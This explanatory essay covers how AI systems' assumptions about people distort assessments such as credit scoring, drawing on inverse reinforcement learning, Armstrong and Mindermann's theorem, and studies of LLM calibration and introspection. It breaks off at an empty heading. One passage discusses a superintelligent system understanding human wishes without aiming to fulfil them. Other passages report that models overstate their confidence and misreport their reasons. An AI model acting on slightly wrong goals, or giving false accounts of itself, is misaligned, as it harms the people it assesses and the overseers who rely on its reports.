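# How AI systems' mistaken models of humans and other agents distort their assessments of people

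## What an AI system's judgement of a person consists of

An AI system assesses a person when it uses a record of what she has done, said or written to judge her ability, values, intentions or trustworthiness. Credit agencies score borrowers this way, US school districts rate teachers with statistical models, and the US justice system uses software to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Researchers now also infer people's personality, mood and values from their essays and social-media posts using large language models (LLMs), systems that learn from very large bodies of text to predict and produce language.

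Such a system infers the trait it reports from the record, rather than observing it. It relies on a model of a person, meaning the assumptions, written down or learned, that it uses to predict what people do and infer why they did it. If the assumptions are wrong, the assessment can be wrong even when every fact in the file is correct. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) takes an example from a Human Rights Watch report on Universal Credit, a UK benefit. The system added up a claimant's wages over a rolling month, so a worker whose employer paid her £1,000 on 30 March and £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month, and lose money she was due. Both payments were real, but the system's assumption about when wages arrive was wrong.

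### Record, model, trait and decision

A loan refusal that reached the Court of Justice of the European Union shows all the parts of an assessment. According to *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a lender refused OQ a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, passed on negative information about her. SCHUFA uses certain characteristics of a person to calculate a score, which is the probability that she will behave in some way, such as repaying a loan. The score is based on the assumption, stated in the judgment, that a person who resembles a group whose members have behaved in a certain way can be expected to behave similarly.

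This case involves four things that are easy to confuse: the record of what OQ did; the model, here the assumption that similar people behave similarly; the trait the lender infers from the score, which German law describes as a person's "ability and willingness to pay"; and the decision to refuse the loan.

Jacobs and Wallach argue that many of the harms people attribute to computer systems come from a mismatch between a trait and how designers chose to measure it. One widely used US system measures teachers' effectiveness by changes in their pupils' test scores, and its equations attribute a pupil's departure from the average score only to her current and past teachers. COMPAS, a risk-assessment tool in the US justice system, defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. An arrest depends on what the police do as well as what the defendant does, so a high risk score may partly reflect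 where officers patrol.

The dispute in OQ's case was whether SCHUFA's score was only an assessment or also a decision. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its partners, the lenders, made the decisions. The CJEU held that producing a score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that when a consumer applies to a bank for a loan, an insufficient score leads to refusal in almost all cases. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data-protection law, allows such automated decisions only under certain conditions. The judges also noted that if only the lender made a decision, the agency would not have to explain to OQ how it had reached the score, and the lender could not do so because it generally does not have the information.

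An assessment is separate from the decision only to the extent that somebody weighs it against other evidence and sometimes departs from it. A lender who does this can make a defensible decision with a rough score, for instance by phoning the borrower first. If nobody does this, nothing corrects the model's errors before they affect the person being assessed.

### Forward models, inverse models and a missed payment

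A forward model predicts behaviour from a person's goals, beliefs and abilities, and an inverse model infers any of these from observed behaviour. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (Ho and Griffiths, 2021) describes the forward model as part of the inverse model. A system that is wrong about how forgetful people behave will therefore also misjudge who is forgetful.

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, makes the connection exact. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, write it out for inferring preferences from choices. Applied to a borrower who misses a payment, it becomes:

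P(explanation | missed payment) = P(missed payment | explanation) × P(explanation) ÷ P(missed payment)

P(explanation), the prior or base rate, is how common the explanation is among borrowers before anyone looks at this one. P(missed payment | explanation) is the likelihood, which comes from the forward model. The divisor is how often borrowers miss payments for any reason. The result is the posterior, the probability of the explanation given the missed payment.

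Forgetfulness, lack of money and unwillingness to pay all predict a missed payment. Suppose, using invented figures, that 840 of 1,000 borrowers always pay and the other 160 each have exactly one of these problems, divided as follows.

| Explanation | Borrowers per 1,000 | Chance of missing a payment | Missed payments | Share of missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetfulness | 100 | 20% | 20 | 34% |
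| Lack of money | 50 | 60% | 30 | 51% |
| Unwillingness to pay | 10 | 90% | 9 | 15% |

Borrowers who are unwilling to repay are the most likely to miss a payment, but they are so rare that unwillingness is the least likely explanation for a missed payment. An assessor who considers only how well a missed payment fits unwillingness, and not how rare unwillingness is, will accuse too many people.

Now suppose the designers left forgetfulness out of the model. The remaining causes account for only 39 missed payments, so the share attributed to unwillingness rises from 15% to 23%, although nothing about the borrower has changed. This is misspecification, a mismatch between the model a system assumes and the process that produced the behaviour.

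Further evidence does not necessarily correct a judgement based on an incomplete model. Suppose the borrower pays the day after a reminder, which nine in ten forgetful borrowers would do, but only one in ten of the others. With the full model, the probability of forgetfulness rises to 82% and that of unwillingness drops to 4%. With the model that lacks forgetfulness, the probability of unwillingness stays at 23%, because that model predicts the same response to a reminder from a borrower without money as from an unwilling one. Even a model that includes every explanation can fail to identify the right one, since behaviour alone often fits several equally well.

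A lender may be able to forecast next month's payment without knowing why a borrower missed earlier ones. She needs to know why to decide how to respond, because a reminder helps a borrower who forgot but not one who has lost his job.

### Models on paper and models absorbed from text

Some systems have an explicit model of a person that others can inspect. The standard example is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers an agent's reward function from its behaviour. A reward function represents what the agent values by assigning a number to each state or action. The designers list the situations the agent can be in, the actions it can take and the results of each action. They also specify a planner, which is the process, including any biases, that turns a reward function into behaviour. Usually they assume noisy rationality, which means that people choose better options more often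 and that their errors are random. The system then looks for the reward function that best explains what the person did.

In an essay on the pitfalls of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), Steinhardt and Evans stress that nobody observes a person's reward function directly, and they give two examples of how a system can infer it wrongly. If someone travels to a café that has already closed, a system whose designers assumed that people have full information may conclude that she wanted a walk. If someone else keeps forgetting his passwords and resetting them, the system may infer that he intends to reset them. A reviewer can trace each mistake to an assumption in the specification and change that assumption.

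Designers can also have a system learn its forward model from records of behaviour. Ho and Griffiths report that in a 2015 competition to predict people's choices between gambles, with 90 pairs of gambles to learn from, models built by psychologists and economists tended to beat off-the-shelf machine learning. They also report that with more than 10,000 pairs, a neural network with no theory built in predicted people's choices better than any existing theory. Such a model is harder to interpret than an IRL specification, but its designers can test it on choices outside its training data.

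An LLM differs on both counts. Nobody wrote its model of a person, and its basic training is to predict text, where behaviour appears only as somebody reported it. Researchers have to infer this model, which Liu and colleagues call implicit, by giving the LLM a situation and comparing its prediction with what people did. When Liu and colleagues did this with thousands of gambling problems, people's choices correlated 0.48 with the rule of always taking the option with the higher expected value. When prompted to reason step by step, GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, predicted that people would follow the rule much more closely, with a correlation of 0.94.

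### Why an LLM may learn how people are described

Liu and colleagues suggest that one reason is editing, which removes mistakes and faulty reasoning from books, news articles and blog posts, so the people in them may look more sensible than real people are. Selection probably adds to this, because few people write about a bill they forgot and paid the next day, while a default that ends in court produces many documents. No one has directly tested either explanation.

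Some indirect support comes from a second task, in which Liu and colleagues had LLMs judge how strongly each of 47 observed choices showed a preference for a certain item. Psychologists had earlier given the same task to people, and GPT-4o's ranking correlated 0.97 with the human ranking. People doing this task treat the person they are watching as almost perfectly rational, although they are not that rational themselves. So the LLM matched how people interpret one another's choices much better than it matched how people actually choose. These are two laboratory tasks and models from 2024, and the gap may be smaller elsewhere. The gap explains why an LLM's account of a person can convince a human reader and still be wrong, since the reader is likely to share the error.

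Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, go much further. They argue that LLMs learn patterns in language but form no beliefs about what is true, and that making a model larger only makes its language more plausible. They support this claim with argument rather than measurement, and it seems too strong as a guide to how well LLMs can predict people. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, tested LLMs on the recorded responses of 208,021 participants in psychological experiments. Base models, which have only learned to predict text, got better at predicting those responses from one generation to the next, so text evidently holds a good deal of information about behaviour.

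Post-training, the stage that turns a base model into a useful assistant, made the predictions worse in almost every comparison that Binz and colleagues ran. The average loss was small, but it has grown. It was 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for those trained to reason. In the Qwen family of open models, it rose from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5.

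Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, offer the explanation that post-training shifts a model's predictions towards behaviour people endorse, because it rewards answers that human raters approve of. They compared 120 base models with their post-trained counterparts on 10,050 human decisions in bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and repeated games. The base model predicted better in 213 of 235 comparisons. People in these games bluff and retaliate, which raters seldom approve of. The result reversed for simple lotteries and for games played only once, where the post-trained model predicted better in 57 of 71 pairs. The lottery result is consistent with Liu and colleagues' finding on gambles, since a post-trained model can beat its base version and still overrate people's rationality.

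The reversal matters for anyone using an LLM to assess people, because a borrower in arrears or an employee in a dispute has a history with the other side. That looks more like the repeated games, where post-training hurt performance. Shapira and colleagues could test only models with published weights, so the size of the effect in leading commercial systems is unknown.

Predicting people in general is also easier than predicting a particular person. When Binz and colleagues added facts about the participant to the prompt, such as age, education and clinical diagnosis, the predictions hardly changed. Richer records help somewhat. In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) had leading LLMs score psychological traits from what people had written or answered, and the scores correlated between 0.320 and 0.353 with the people's own reports. A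 correlation of 0.35 accounts for about an eighth of the variation between people. Their own model, trained for the purpose, reached only 0.390. Self-reports are imperfect and may explain some of the shortfall, but these figures are a weak basis for judging an individual.

### What is assessed, and where else errors come from

Assessments of people concern their abilities (what they can do), their values (what they care about) and their intentions (what they are trying to bring about). Judgements of trustworthiness mostly combine the three. A missed loan payment can reflect any of them. One borrower may lack the money to pay, and another may be forgetful, which is a different limitation. A third may care less about the loan than about his other expenses, and a fourth may never have intended to repay. Their records may look identical, but a lender who mistakes inability for dishonesty will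 treat a person in difficulty as a fraudster.

Two more sources of error lie outside the system's model of the person being assessed. The first is its self-model, which is what it represents or reports about its own abilities, tendencies and internal states. When an LLM gives its confidence in an assessment, or lists the facts that led to it, it is making claims about itself that may be false. The second is its beliefs about other kinds of agents. If a borrower leaves her bills to an AI agent and the agent misses a payment, a forward model of human forgetfulness or reluctance does not apply.

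The checks start with the assumptions that behaviour cannot confirm or refute and with the system's knowledge of itself, because every later result depends on them. They then cover, in order, the system's estimates of ability, values and intentions; its treatment of different groups and of AI systems; and the effect of an error on the decision. The remedies come last and include not using the assessment.

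## Listing the assumptions that behaviour cannot settle

A highly intelligent system can still be wrong about a person, because her behaviour fits more than one account of what she wants. The system can rule out some of these accounts by observing more of her behaviour. To choose among the rest, it must make assumptions that her behaviour cannot settle, and accurate predictions of what she will do are not evidence that those assumptions are right.

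Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a version of this for values. Researchers working on inverse reinforcement learning already knew of two ways in which behaviour fails to determine a reward function. Doubling every reward does not change which action is best, so behaviour cannot distinguish the two functions, but the difference doesn't matter for choosing actions. A person observed in a single setting may also have preferences that never come into play there, but observing her in other settings can reveal them. Armstrong and Mindermann add a third ambiguity, which arises when the person makes mistakes. Unless a system assumes something about how she errs, it cannot work out what she values, however many settings it observes her in.

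### Any values fit any behaviour

The argument divides a person into her reward function, R, and her planner, p. The planner turns R into a policy, π, which is what she does in every situation, written p(R) = π. A planner and a reward function are compatible with her behaviour if they produce exactly her policy.

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the system already knows a person's whole policy, including what she would do in situations she has never met. It can predict her perfectly, so it has nothing left to learn from watching her. It still has to work out which planner and which reward function produced the policy.

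Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner maps that reward function to that policy. The one-line proof is to choose the planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed policy. We therefore can't infer anything about what a person values from her behaviour without assuming something about her planner.

Bayes' rule leads to the same conclusion. To infer values from behaviour, a system needs the likelihood, which depends on the planner:

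P(behaviour | values) = sum over all planners of P(behaviour | values, planner) × P(planner)

P(planner) is the probability the system assigns to each way of thinking and erring before it has seen any behaviour. Without it, the likelihood is undefined. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption.

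### A borrower and a reminder

A borrower leaves a bill unpaid until a reminder arrives, then pays it. Her policy covers two situations, before and after the reminder, and two actions, paying and leaving the bill. At least five combinations of values and planner produce this policy. In the table, the first number in each cell is the value she places on paying and the second is the value she places on leaving the bill.

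| Account of the borrower | Before the reminder (pay / leave) | After the reminder (pay / leave) | What her planner does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetful | 1 / −1 | 1 / −1 | Leaves the bill before the reminder whatever she values, then picks the higher number |
| Indifferent | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | Leaves the bill, then pays, whatever she values |
| Always does what she wants | 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 | Picks the higher number |
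| Always does what she least wants | 0 / −1 | −1 / 0 | Picks the lower number |
| Forgetful, with signs reversed | −1 / 1 | −1 / 1 | Leaves the bill before the reminder whatever she values, then picks the lower number |

The middle three accounts are what Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate pairs, which anyone can construct from a person's policy without knowing anything else about her. The last account reverses both the forgetful borrower's values and the way her planner responds to them. The reversals cancel out, so a borrower who hates paying and does the opposite of what she wants behaves just like one who wants to pay.

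Most of these accounts sound absurd, but the borrower who always does what she wants could easily be real. She prefers to keep her money until the lender gets serious, then prefers to pay. Lenders often suspect this of late payers, and a system whose designers assumed that people act rationally will reach the same conclusion about a borrower who forgot. Watching her handle fifty more bills the same way would not show which account is right, since all five predict the same behaviour.

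### Why the simplest account need not be the true one

When several theories fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann ask whether this rule would identify the true account here. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something.

Applying the planner to the reward function in any compatible pair yields the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. The degenerate pairs consist of the policy plus a few short instructions, such as "pick the higher number", so they are close to the minimum complexity. Armstrong and Mindermann state that this holds only in programming languages that can express those instructions briefly.

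They then argue that the true pair is probably more complex. A realistic account of a forgetful person has to specify how forgetful she is and about what. Their own example is anchoring, the effect of irrelevant numbers on judgement. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they were willing to pay for goods. A full account of a person would have to include how strongly this effect influences her and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account of a borrower who always does what she wants needs no such detail, because she makes no mistakes.

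People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study by Joan Miller, who found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky, whose participants disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles. Some participants changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other answer. So anyone who settles on one account of a person's biases is adding their own judgements.

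This part of the argument is a conjecture, and critics have found a gap in it. Even if the true account is complicated, there may be no simpler one that produces the same behaviour. If a person's goals and habits of thought cause her behaviour, the shortest program that produces it may include them. The degenerate pairs, which start from the finished policy, would then be slightly longer than the true pair.

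Critics also say that the argument would rule out too much. A physicist could explain the universe with an empty starting state and a "law" that lists everything that ever happens, yet nobody thinks this makes simplicity useless in physics. The comparison is only partly convincing, because physicists mainly want a theory to make correct predictions, including about experiments that nobody has yet run. The five accounts of the borrower all make the same predictions, but they differ on exactly what the lender wants to know.

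The objection also does little to rule out the account with reversed signs. A program that picks the lower number is about as long as one that picks the higher number, so the reversed account is about as complicated as the true one. A lender therefore cannot use simplicity to determine whether the borrower wants to pay or wants not to. Everyone rejects the reversed account because they assume that people generally try to get what they want.

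### How bad the wrong account can be

In this literature, regret is the difference between the best result a person could have had, by her own values, and the result she got. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a theorem about regret from Everitt and colleagues, who studied systems that receive corrupted information about their goals. According to the theorem, whatever policy a system follows, there is some reward function for which the policy's regret is at least half the largest possible regret.

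The borrower's case shows where the half comes from. Suppose a system has to decide whether to pay her bill. If she values paying it at 1 and leaving it at −1, the best and worst results are 2 apart. If the system pays, its regret is 0 if those are her values and 2 if the signs are reversed. If it leaves the bill, the regrets are 2 and 0. If it tosses a coin, its expected regret is 1 either way. Whatever the system does, its expected regrets under the two sets of values add up to 2, so at least one of them must be 1 or more, which is half the difference between the best and worst results.

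This is the worst case, in which a system has no information about how people err. Designers of real assessors always assume something about people, so this result does not estimate how badly those assessors perform. However, even a slightly wrong assumption can cause serious errors.

### The assumptions people already share

People judge each other's motives every day and often agree. The theorem applies to people as much as to machines, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. They call these "normative assumptions", meaning beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

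Two such assumptions settle the borrower's case. The first is that, once reminded, she chooses the option she values more. This rules out indifference, doing what she least wants, and the account with reversed signs. The second is that a reminder does not change how much she values paying. This rules out the account in which she always does what she wants, leaving only the one in which she forgets.

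The second assumption would be wrong if the reminder threatened a late fee, because a borrower who had been stalling would then have a new reason to pay. A lender can check the reminder for this. If it mentioned no fee, treating prompt payment as a sign of forgetfulness is sensible, but still an assumption.

The theorem is about a system with no prior knowledge of how people err, but psychologists know a good deal about this, and designers can build that knowledge in. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work in which Evans and colleagues gave a system a set of specific biases to consider, such as short-sighted planning, and had it infer a person's biases and preferences together. Behaviour becomes informative again when the list of possible planners is short. But the person's actual bias may not be on the list, as happened when the designers in the earlier loan example left out forgetfulness.

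Armstrong and Mindermann say that their result is "no reason for despair". They hope that a few assumptions about planners and values will allow a system to learn the rest from data. Their theorem leaves it possible to assess what someone values, but shows that every such assessment depends on assumptions from outside the behaviour, so a user can reasonably ask what those assumptions are.

A system could ask the borrower why she didn't pay, but her reply is also behaviour, and the system can learn from it only by assuming something about her honesty and how well she knows herself. If she says she meant to pay and forgot, that is useful evidence, but a borrower who was stalling might say the same. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite evidence that people's reports of their own values change with trivial details such as the order of the questions.

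In principle, looking at how a person reaches a decision could also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Bob can beat her hand only if he holds two particular cards, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls instead of folding. Perhaps she wants to win the money and has calculated that Bob is unlikely to hold those cards. Or perhaps she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win, and his confidence has convinced her that he does hold them. The two sets of values are exact opposites in this hand, and Alice is acting rationally in both cases.

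If Alice were a computer program, a reader could check the code to see whether she had relied on the cards or on Bob's manner, provided the variables stood for what their names suggested. If Alice were human, someone would first have to establish what her brain activity represents. One could instead watch how Alice plays when she knows Bob's cards, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this already involves many normative assumptions.

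### Would a superintelligent system understand people?

Many people who fear a superintelligence, an AI system that exceeds human intelligence in practically every domain, do not expect it to misunderstand what people want. They are replying to a reassuring argument. According to that argument, if an AI system cannot see that people who ask for happiness do not want a permanent drip of a pleasure-inducing drug, it is too stupid to be dangerous, and a cleverer system would see what people meant and do it.

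The reply is that a system may understand a person's wish better than she does without having the goal of fulfilling it. Programmers have to specify an AI system's goals before it is intelligent enough to help them do so. If they get the goals slightly wrong, the finished system may understand the mistake perfectly but have no reason to correct it. On this view, the danger lies in the system's goals rather than its knowledge.

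This seems right about values that nearly everyone shares. A system that could outwit humanity would surely know that people do not want the drip. But concluding that it would also judge individuals reliably conflates two pairs of distinct things.

Predicting behaviour is different from identifying its causes. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem already assumes that the system predicts behaviour perfectly, so better predictions do not avoid its conclusion. However, a superintelligent system could read everything people have written about each other's motives and also learn to predict their judgements. Asked about the borrower, it would say that she forgot, because most people would say so. It would in effect be adopting people's normative assumptions, which is probably the most anyone can ask of it.

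Its answers would then be about as good as people's own, and would share the tendency Liu and colleagues described to overrate other people's rationality. A more intelligent system might notice the error by comparing people's interpretations with what psychologists have measured. But to correct it, the system would need a standard for what counts as a mistake, and Miller's American and Indian participants might not have agreed on one.

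The other distinction is between knowing about people in general and knowing about a particular person. In the invented figures used earlier for 1,000 borrowers, 59 missed a payment, 30 of them because they lacked money. Suppose a system has these exact figures but no information about any individual borrower except whether she missed a payment. Its best guess for each missed payment is lack of money, which is wrong for 29 of the 59 borrowers, or 49%, even though its model of people is perfect and its reasoning contains no error.

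Another fact would help, such as how soon the borrower paid after a reminder. A more intelligent system may be better at working out which fact to ask for, and it may notice details in the file that others miss, but it cannot extract information that the file does not contain. The computer scientist Neil Lawrence makes a similar argument about forecasting in a passage quoted in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, saying that beyond a certain point in the future, more computing power no longer helps because "uncertainty dominates".

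### Intelligence and mistakes

The online essay *Superintelligent AI will make mistakes* gives another reason to expect errors. It distinguishes knowing facts from knowing how to do something. In the discussion below the essay, its author says people gain most of their theoretical knowledge by trying things and writing down what happened. A superintelligent system attempting something radically new would have no such record to learn from, and its mistakes could be catastrophic even if it meant no harm. The author also doubts that people could recognise the mistakes.

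It is especially difficult to learn to judge people through trial and error, because many of the errors are never discovered. For example, a lender who turns away a reliable borrower does not see the payments she would have made.

One reader of the essay disagrees, and predicts that an extremely intelligent system will make almost no mistakes. The reader argues that such a system would rely on simulations, which need relatively little data because their millions of parts are identical and follow the same rules. The system could use a model of atoms to build models of molecules, and use those to build models of cells, people and eventually the world.

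The argument is plausible for atoms, which are alike, but people differ from one another. To simulate a particular borrower, the system would need details of her brain and circumstances that no loan file contains. With those details, it could predict what she would do and test how she would respond to a hundred different reminders. But somebody would still have to decide which parts of the simulation were her values and which were her mistakes.

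Both sides of this disagreement treat intelligence as something a system has more or less of. The philosophical paper *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* criticises this picture, which places every system on a single scale with humans as the benchmark. The essay *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* questions whether a general intelligence would be formidable in every domain, and observes that even humans would be hopeless at predicting a complicated computer program chosen at random. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* goes further and calls superintelligence, as people usually conceive of it, incoherent.

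One can reject that last claim and still doubt that skill in other fields guarantees skill at judging people. Binz and colleagues found that post-training, which makes today's LLMs more useful, also tends to make them worse at predicting people, which is some reason for doubt. A high score in mathematics or programming is therefore weak evidence that a system can tell a forgetful borrower from a dishonest one.

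The argument about motives has a counterpart in ordinary assessment. A system may contain the information needed to judge a borrower correctly and still give a different answer, for example because its developers trained it to reproduce past loan officers' decisions. The result for her is the same as if the system had misjudged her, but the remedy differs. More information about her would help correct a misjudgment, but it would do little for a system whose training rewards copying the officers' mistakes.

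### The assumptions to ask for

Five assumptions most affect how a system interprets behaviour. A developer should be able to state all of them before anyone relies on the system's assessments.

| Assumption | What to ask the developer | How it changes the reading of a missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Rationality | Which kinds of mistake can the system recognise? | If forgetting is not among them, the system has to explain a forgotten bill by lack of money or unwillingness to pay. |
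| Knowledge | What does the system assume the person knew at the time? | A borrower whose bill went to her old address did not decide to ignore it. |
| Options available | What does the system assume the person could have done instead? | A borrower whose bank had frozen her account could not have paid. |
| Time horizon | How far ahead does the system assume the person was planning? | Repairing the car she drives to work before paying the loan looks careless over one month and prudent over a year. |
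| Honesty | When does the system take what people say and do at face value? | "I forgot" is good evidence from an honest borrower and weak evidence from one who is stalling. |

The question about options should also cover pressure from other people and from the system itself. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and then concludes from their purchases that they really like the products. An employer who rewards staff for answering messages at midnight could make the same mistake by concluding that they enjoy working late.

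These assumptions depend on each other. A lender who knows that the borrower received the bill, had the money and tells the truth can learn a good deal from her behaviour about whether she forgets things, but a lender who is unsure about all five assumptions can learn very little. Developers should therefore state the assumptions together and say which they have checked and how.

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that a system cannot work out why people did not pay, or what they care about, from their behaviour alone. A system that reports either must therefore make assumptions, even if its developer says it learns everything from data. The developer's claim can be nearly true of a system that only forecasts whether people will pay. Some researchers propose avoiding the difficulty by building AI systems without models of people, but a system whose purpose is to assess people needs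 such a model.

How easily a developer can list these assumptions depends on the type of system. An IRL specification already lists them, but in a credit score they are partly hidden in the choice of data. If the data don't include where the lender sent the bill, the score treats every borrower as if she had received it. With an LLM, a reviewer can look for assumptions by giving it two versions of a borrower's file that differ in a single fact, such as whether the bill went to the right address. If both versions get the same assessment in many such pairs, the LLM is probably ignoring that fact, even if its written explanation mentions it.

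An LLM that passes this test takes the address into account when the file contains it. The test cannot show where this borrower's bill went. Someone has to check with the sender or ask the borrower to find that out.

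## Testing what the system knows about itself

An LLM that assesses a borrower can also report that it is 90% confident, that it would have judged a richer customer the same way, and that it based its verdict on two missed payments. These claims come from the LLM's self-model, and any of them can be false even when the verdict is right.

A system's false model of itself can affect an assessment in three ways. The system may assume that people behave as it does, so if it would never overlook a bill, it treats a borrower's overlooked bill as deliberately unpaid. It may misjudge how reliable its verdict is, so that a loan officer accepts a weak verdict without checking it. Or it may give the borrower a false account of its reasons, so that she spends her appeal disputing a fact that didn't affect the decision.

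How to test a system's account of itself depends on what the account is about.

| What the system reports on | Example | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Its abilities | "I judge files like this correctly nine times in ten." | The share of such files it judged correctly |
| Its behavioural tendencies | "I would keep to this verdict if the loan officer objected." | Its verdicts after a loan officer objects |
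| Its internal states | "I was weighing the missed payments when I answered." | Activity inside the network, which researchers can alter to see whether the report changes |

### Confidence and measured accuracy

A system is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence are right. A loan officer can't use calibration alone to decide which verdicts to check, because a system that gave every verdict with 80% confidence and was right 80% of the time would be perfectly calibrated. Confidence also has to be higher for right verdicts than for wrong ones. Researchers measure this as the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

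Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks before trying it. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. More capable models were not generally better at predicting this, and only the Claude family showed a trend of improvement.

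In a second experiment, each model received nine offers of work, one at a time. It earned $1 for each success and lost $1 for each failure. Barkan and colleagues chose tasks so that the model could solve about half of them. GPT-4.1's estimates of its chances of success hardly changed as its failures accumulated, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to decline about half the offers and made money, though its estimates remained too high. All the models made roughly rational decisions given their estimates, so the losses came mainly from poor self-assessment.

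When Barkan and colleagues asked models for an estimate after every step of longer software tasks, all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went on, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. Models that reason at length before answering did no better than the others.

These models date from 2024 and 2025, but newer ones are overconfident too. *Blind Spots* (2026) compared models' predicted and actual success on tasks they carry out by typing commands into a computer. GLM-5.2, the least overconfident, overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points on one set of tasks and 15 points on a harder set. The much smaller Qwen3.5-9B overestimated its success rate by 38 and 41 points.

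Programming is convenient for such tests because a computer can check the answers. Evidence from tasks that resemble assessment is mixed. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026) compared ways to estimate how far to trust an LLM's grading of student work, and found that asking the LLM for its confidence gave the best-calibrated figures. Larger models gained more in accuracy than in calibration. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) had LLMs judge whether documents were relevant to a search, and measured each model's confidence as the probability it gave its own answer. On yes-or-no judgements, every model's average confidence was above 95%, both when it was right and when it was wrong.

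These results concern different tasks and different measures of confidence, so they do not contradict each other. They also mean that a developer who advertises a confidence score should explain where it comes from. Suppose a lender has staff review every verdict with a confidence below 90%. If the system reports 95% confidence in all 1,000 verdicts and 200 are wrong, staff will review none of the 200.

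Asking a system about something other than its confidence may help predict its failures. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 LLMs rate 38 kinds of task on confidence and six other scales borrowed from psychology. In most settings, ratings of the effort a task needed and of the model's ability predicted failure at least as well as confidence did. Effort was the most informative for reasoning tasks, while ability and confidence worked best for looking up facts.

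Training also helps, though so far only modestly. In *KnowRL* (2025), Kale and Dhami had two small models invent tasks they considered feasible or infeasible, and rewarded them for judging the same task the same way each time. Llama 3.1 8B's later judgement of a task matched its earlier one 34% of the time before training and 43% after 30 rounds. Consistent judgements can still be wrong, but Llama's score on an independent test of answerable and unanswerable questions also rose, from 56 to 63 out of 100.

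### Can a model predict its own behaviour?

A system's report about its own tendency can be checked against what it does, even if nobody knows the right verdict. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models about the answers they would give to various prompts, such as whether an answer would be an even number or would favour gaining wealth. They then gave the models the prompts themselves and compared the answers with the predictions.

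To test whether a model has information about itself that outsiders lack, Binder and colleagues trained it on examples of its own behaviour and trained a second model on the same kind and number of examples. If these examples were a model's only source of information, it should have had no consistent advantage in predicting itself. Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time, while Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6% of the time. Training on more examples did not close the gap.

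Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on another model's answers, without any new examples of self-prediction. Where its behaviour had changed, its self-predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. This is good evidence that the predictions depend on something inside the model, not just on remembered examples.

However, the ability is weak. Without the special training, GPT-4o was right only 32.6% of the time, little better than always naming the most common answer. Even after training, models could not predict features of long answers, such as the tone of a film review they would write. They also had no advantage over other models in predicting whether they would change an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly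 76.5% of the time. An LLM's prediction of whether it will back down when a loan officer questions its answer is therefore no more reliable than another model's prediction.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that ordinary models may lack an ability that needs special training. It also controls for how similar two models are, since a model may predict a similar model almost as well as it predicts itself. With that control, it finds no introspection in models' judgements about language.

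Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, tested newer models without special training. Their benchmark, Introspect-Bench, has 796 items in four tasks. A model predicts a particular word in the answer it will give, predicts which side of an ethical dilemma it will take after reasoning about it, identifies which of five versions of a question produced one of its answers, and guesses a secret word from clues it wrote itself. On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them. If there were no real difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about once in 50 times (p = 0.021). But the comparison is weaker than Binder and colleagues' because the other models were not trained on the behaviour they were predicting. Models that did well on one task did not necessarily do well on the others.

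On ethical dilemmas, GPT-5.2's predictions of its eventual choices were closer to those choices than its immediate answers were. Naphade and colleagues conclude that models have access to their own long-term behaviour, but the request for a prediction may simply have led the model to consider the dilemma more carefully. That explanation fits their finding that, in another model, Qwen3-32B, asking for a prediction made the model spread its attention more widely over the text.

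### Does the system use itself as a template?

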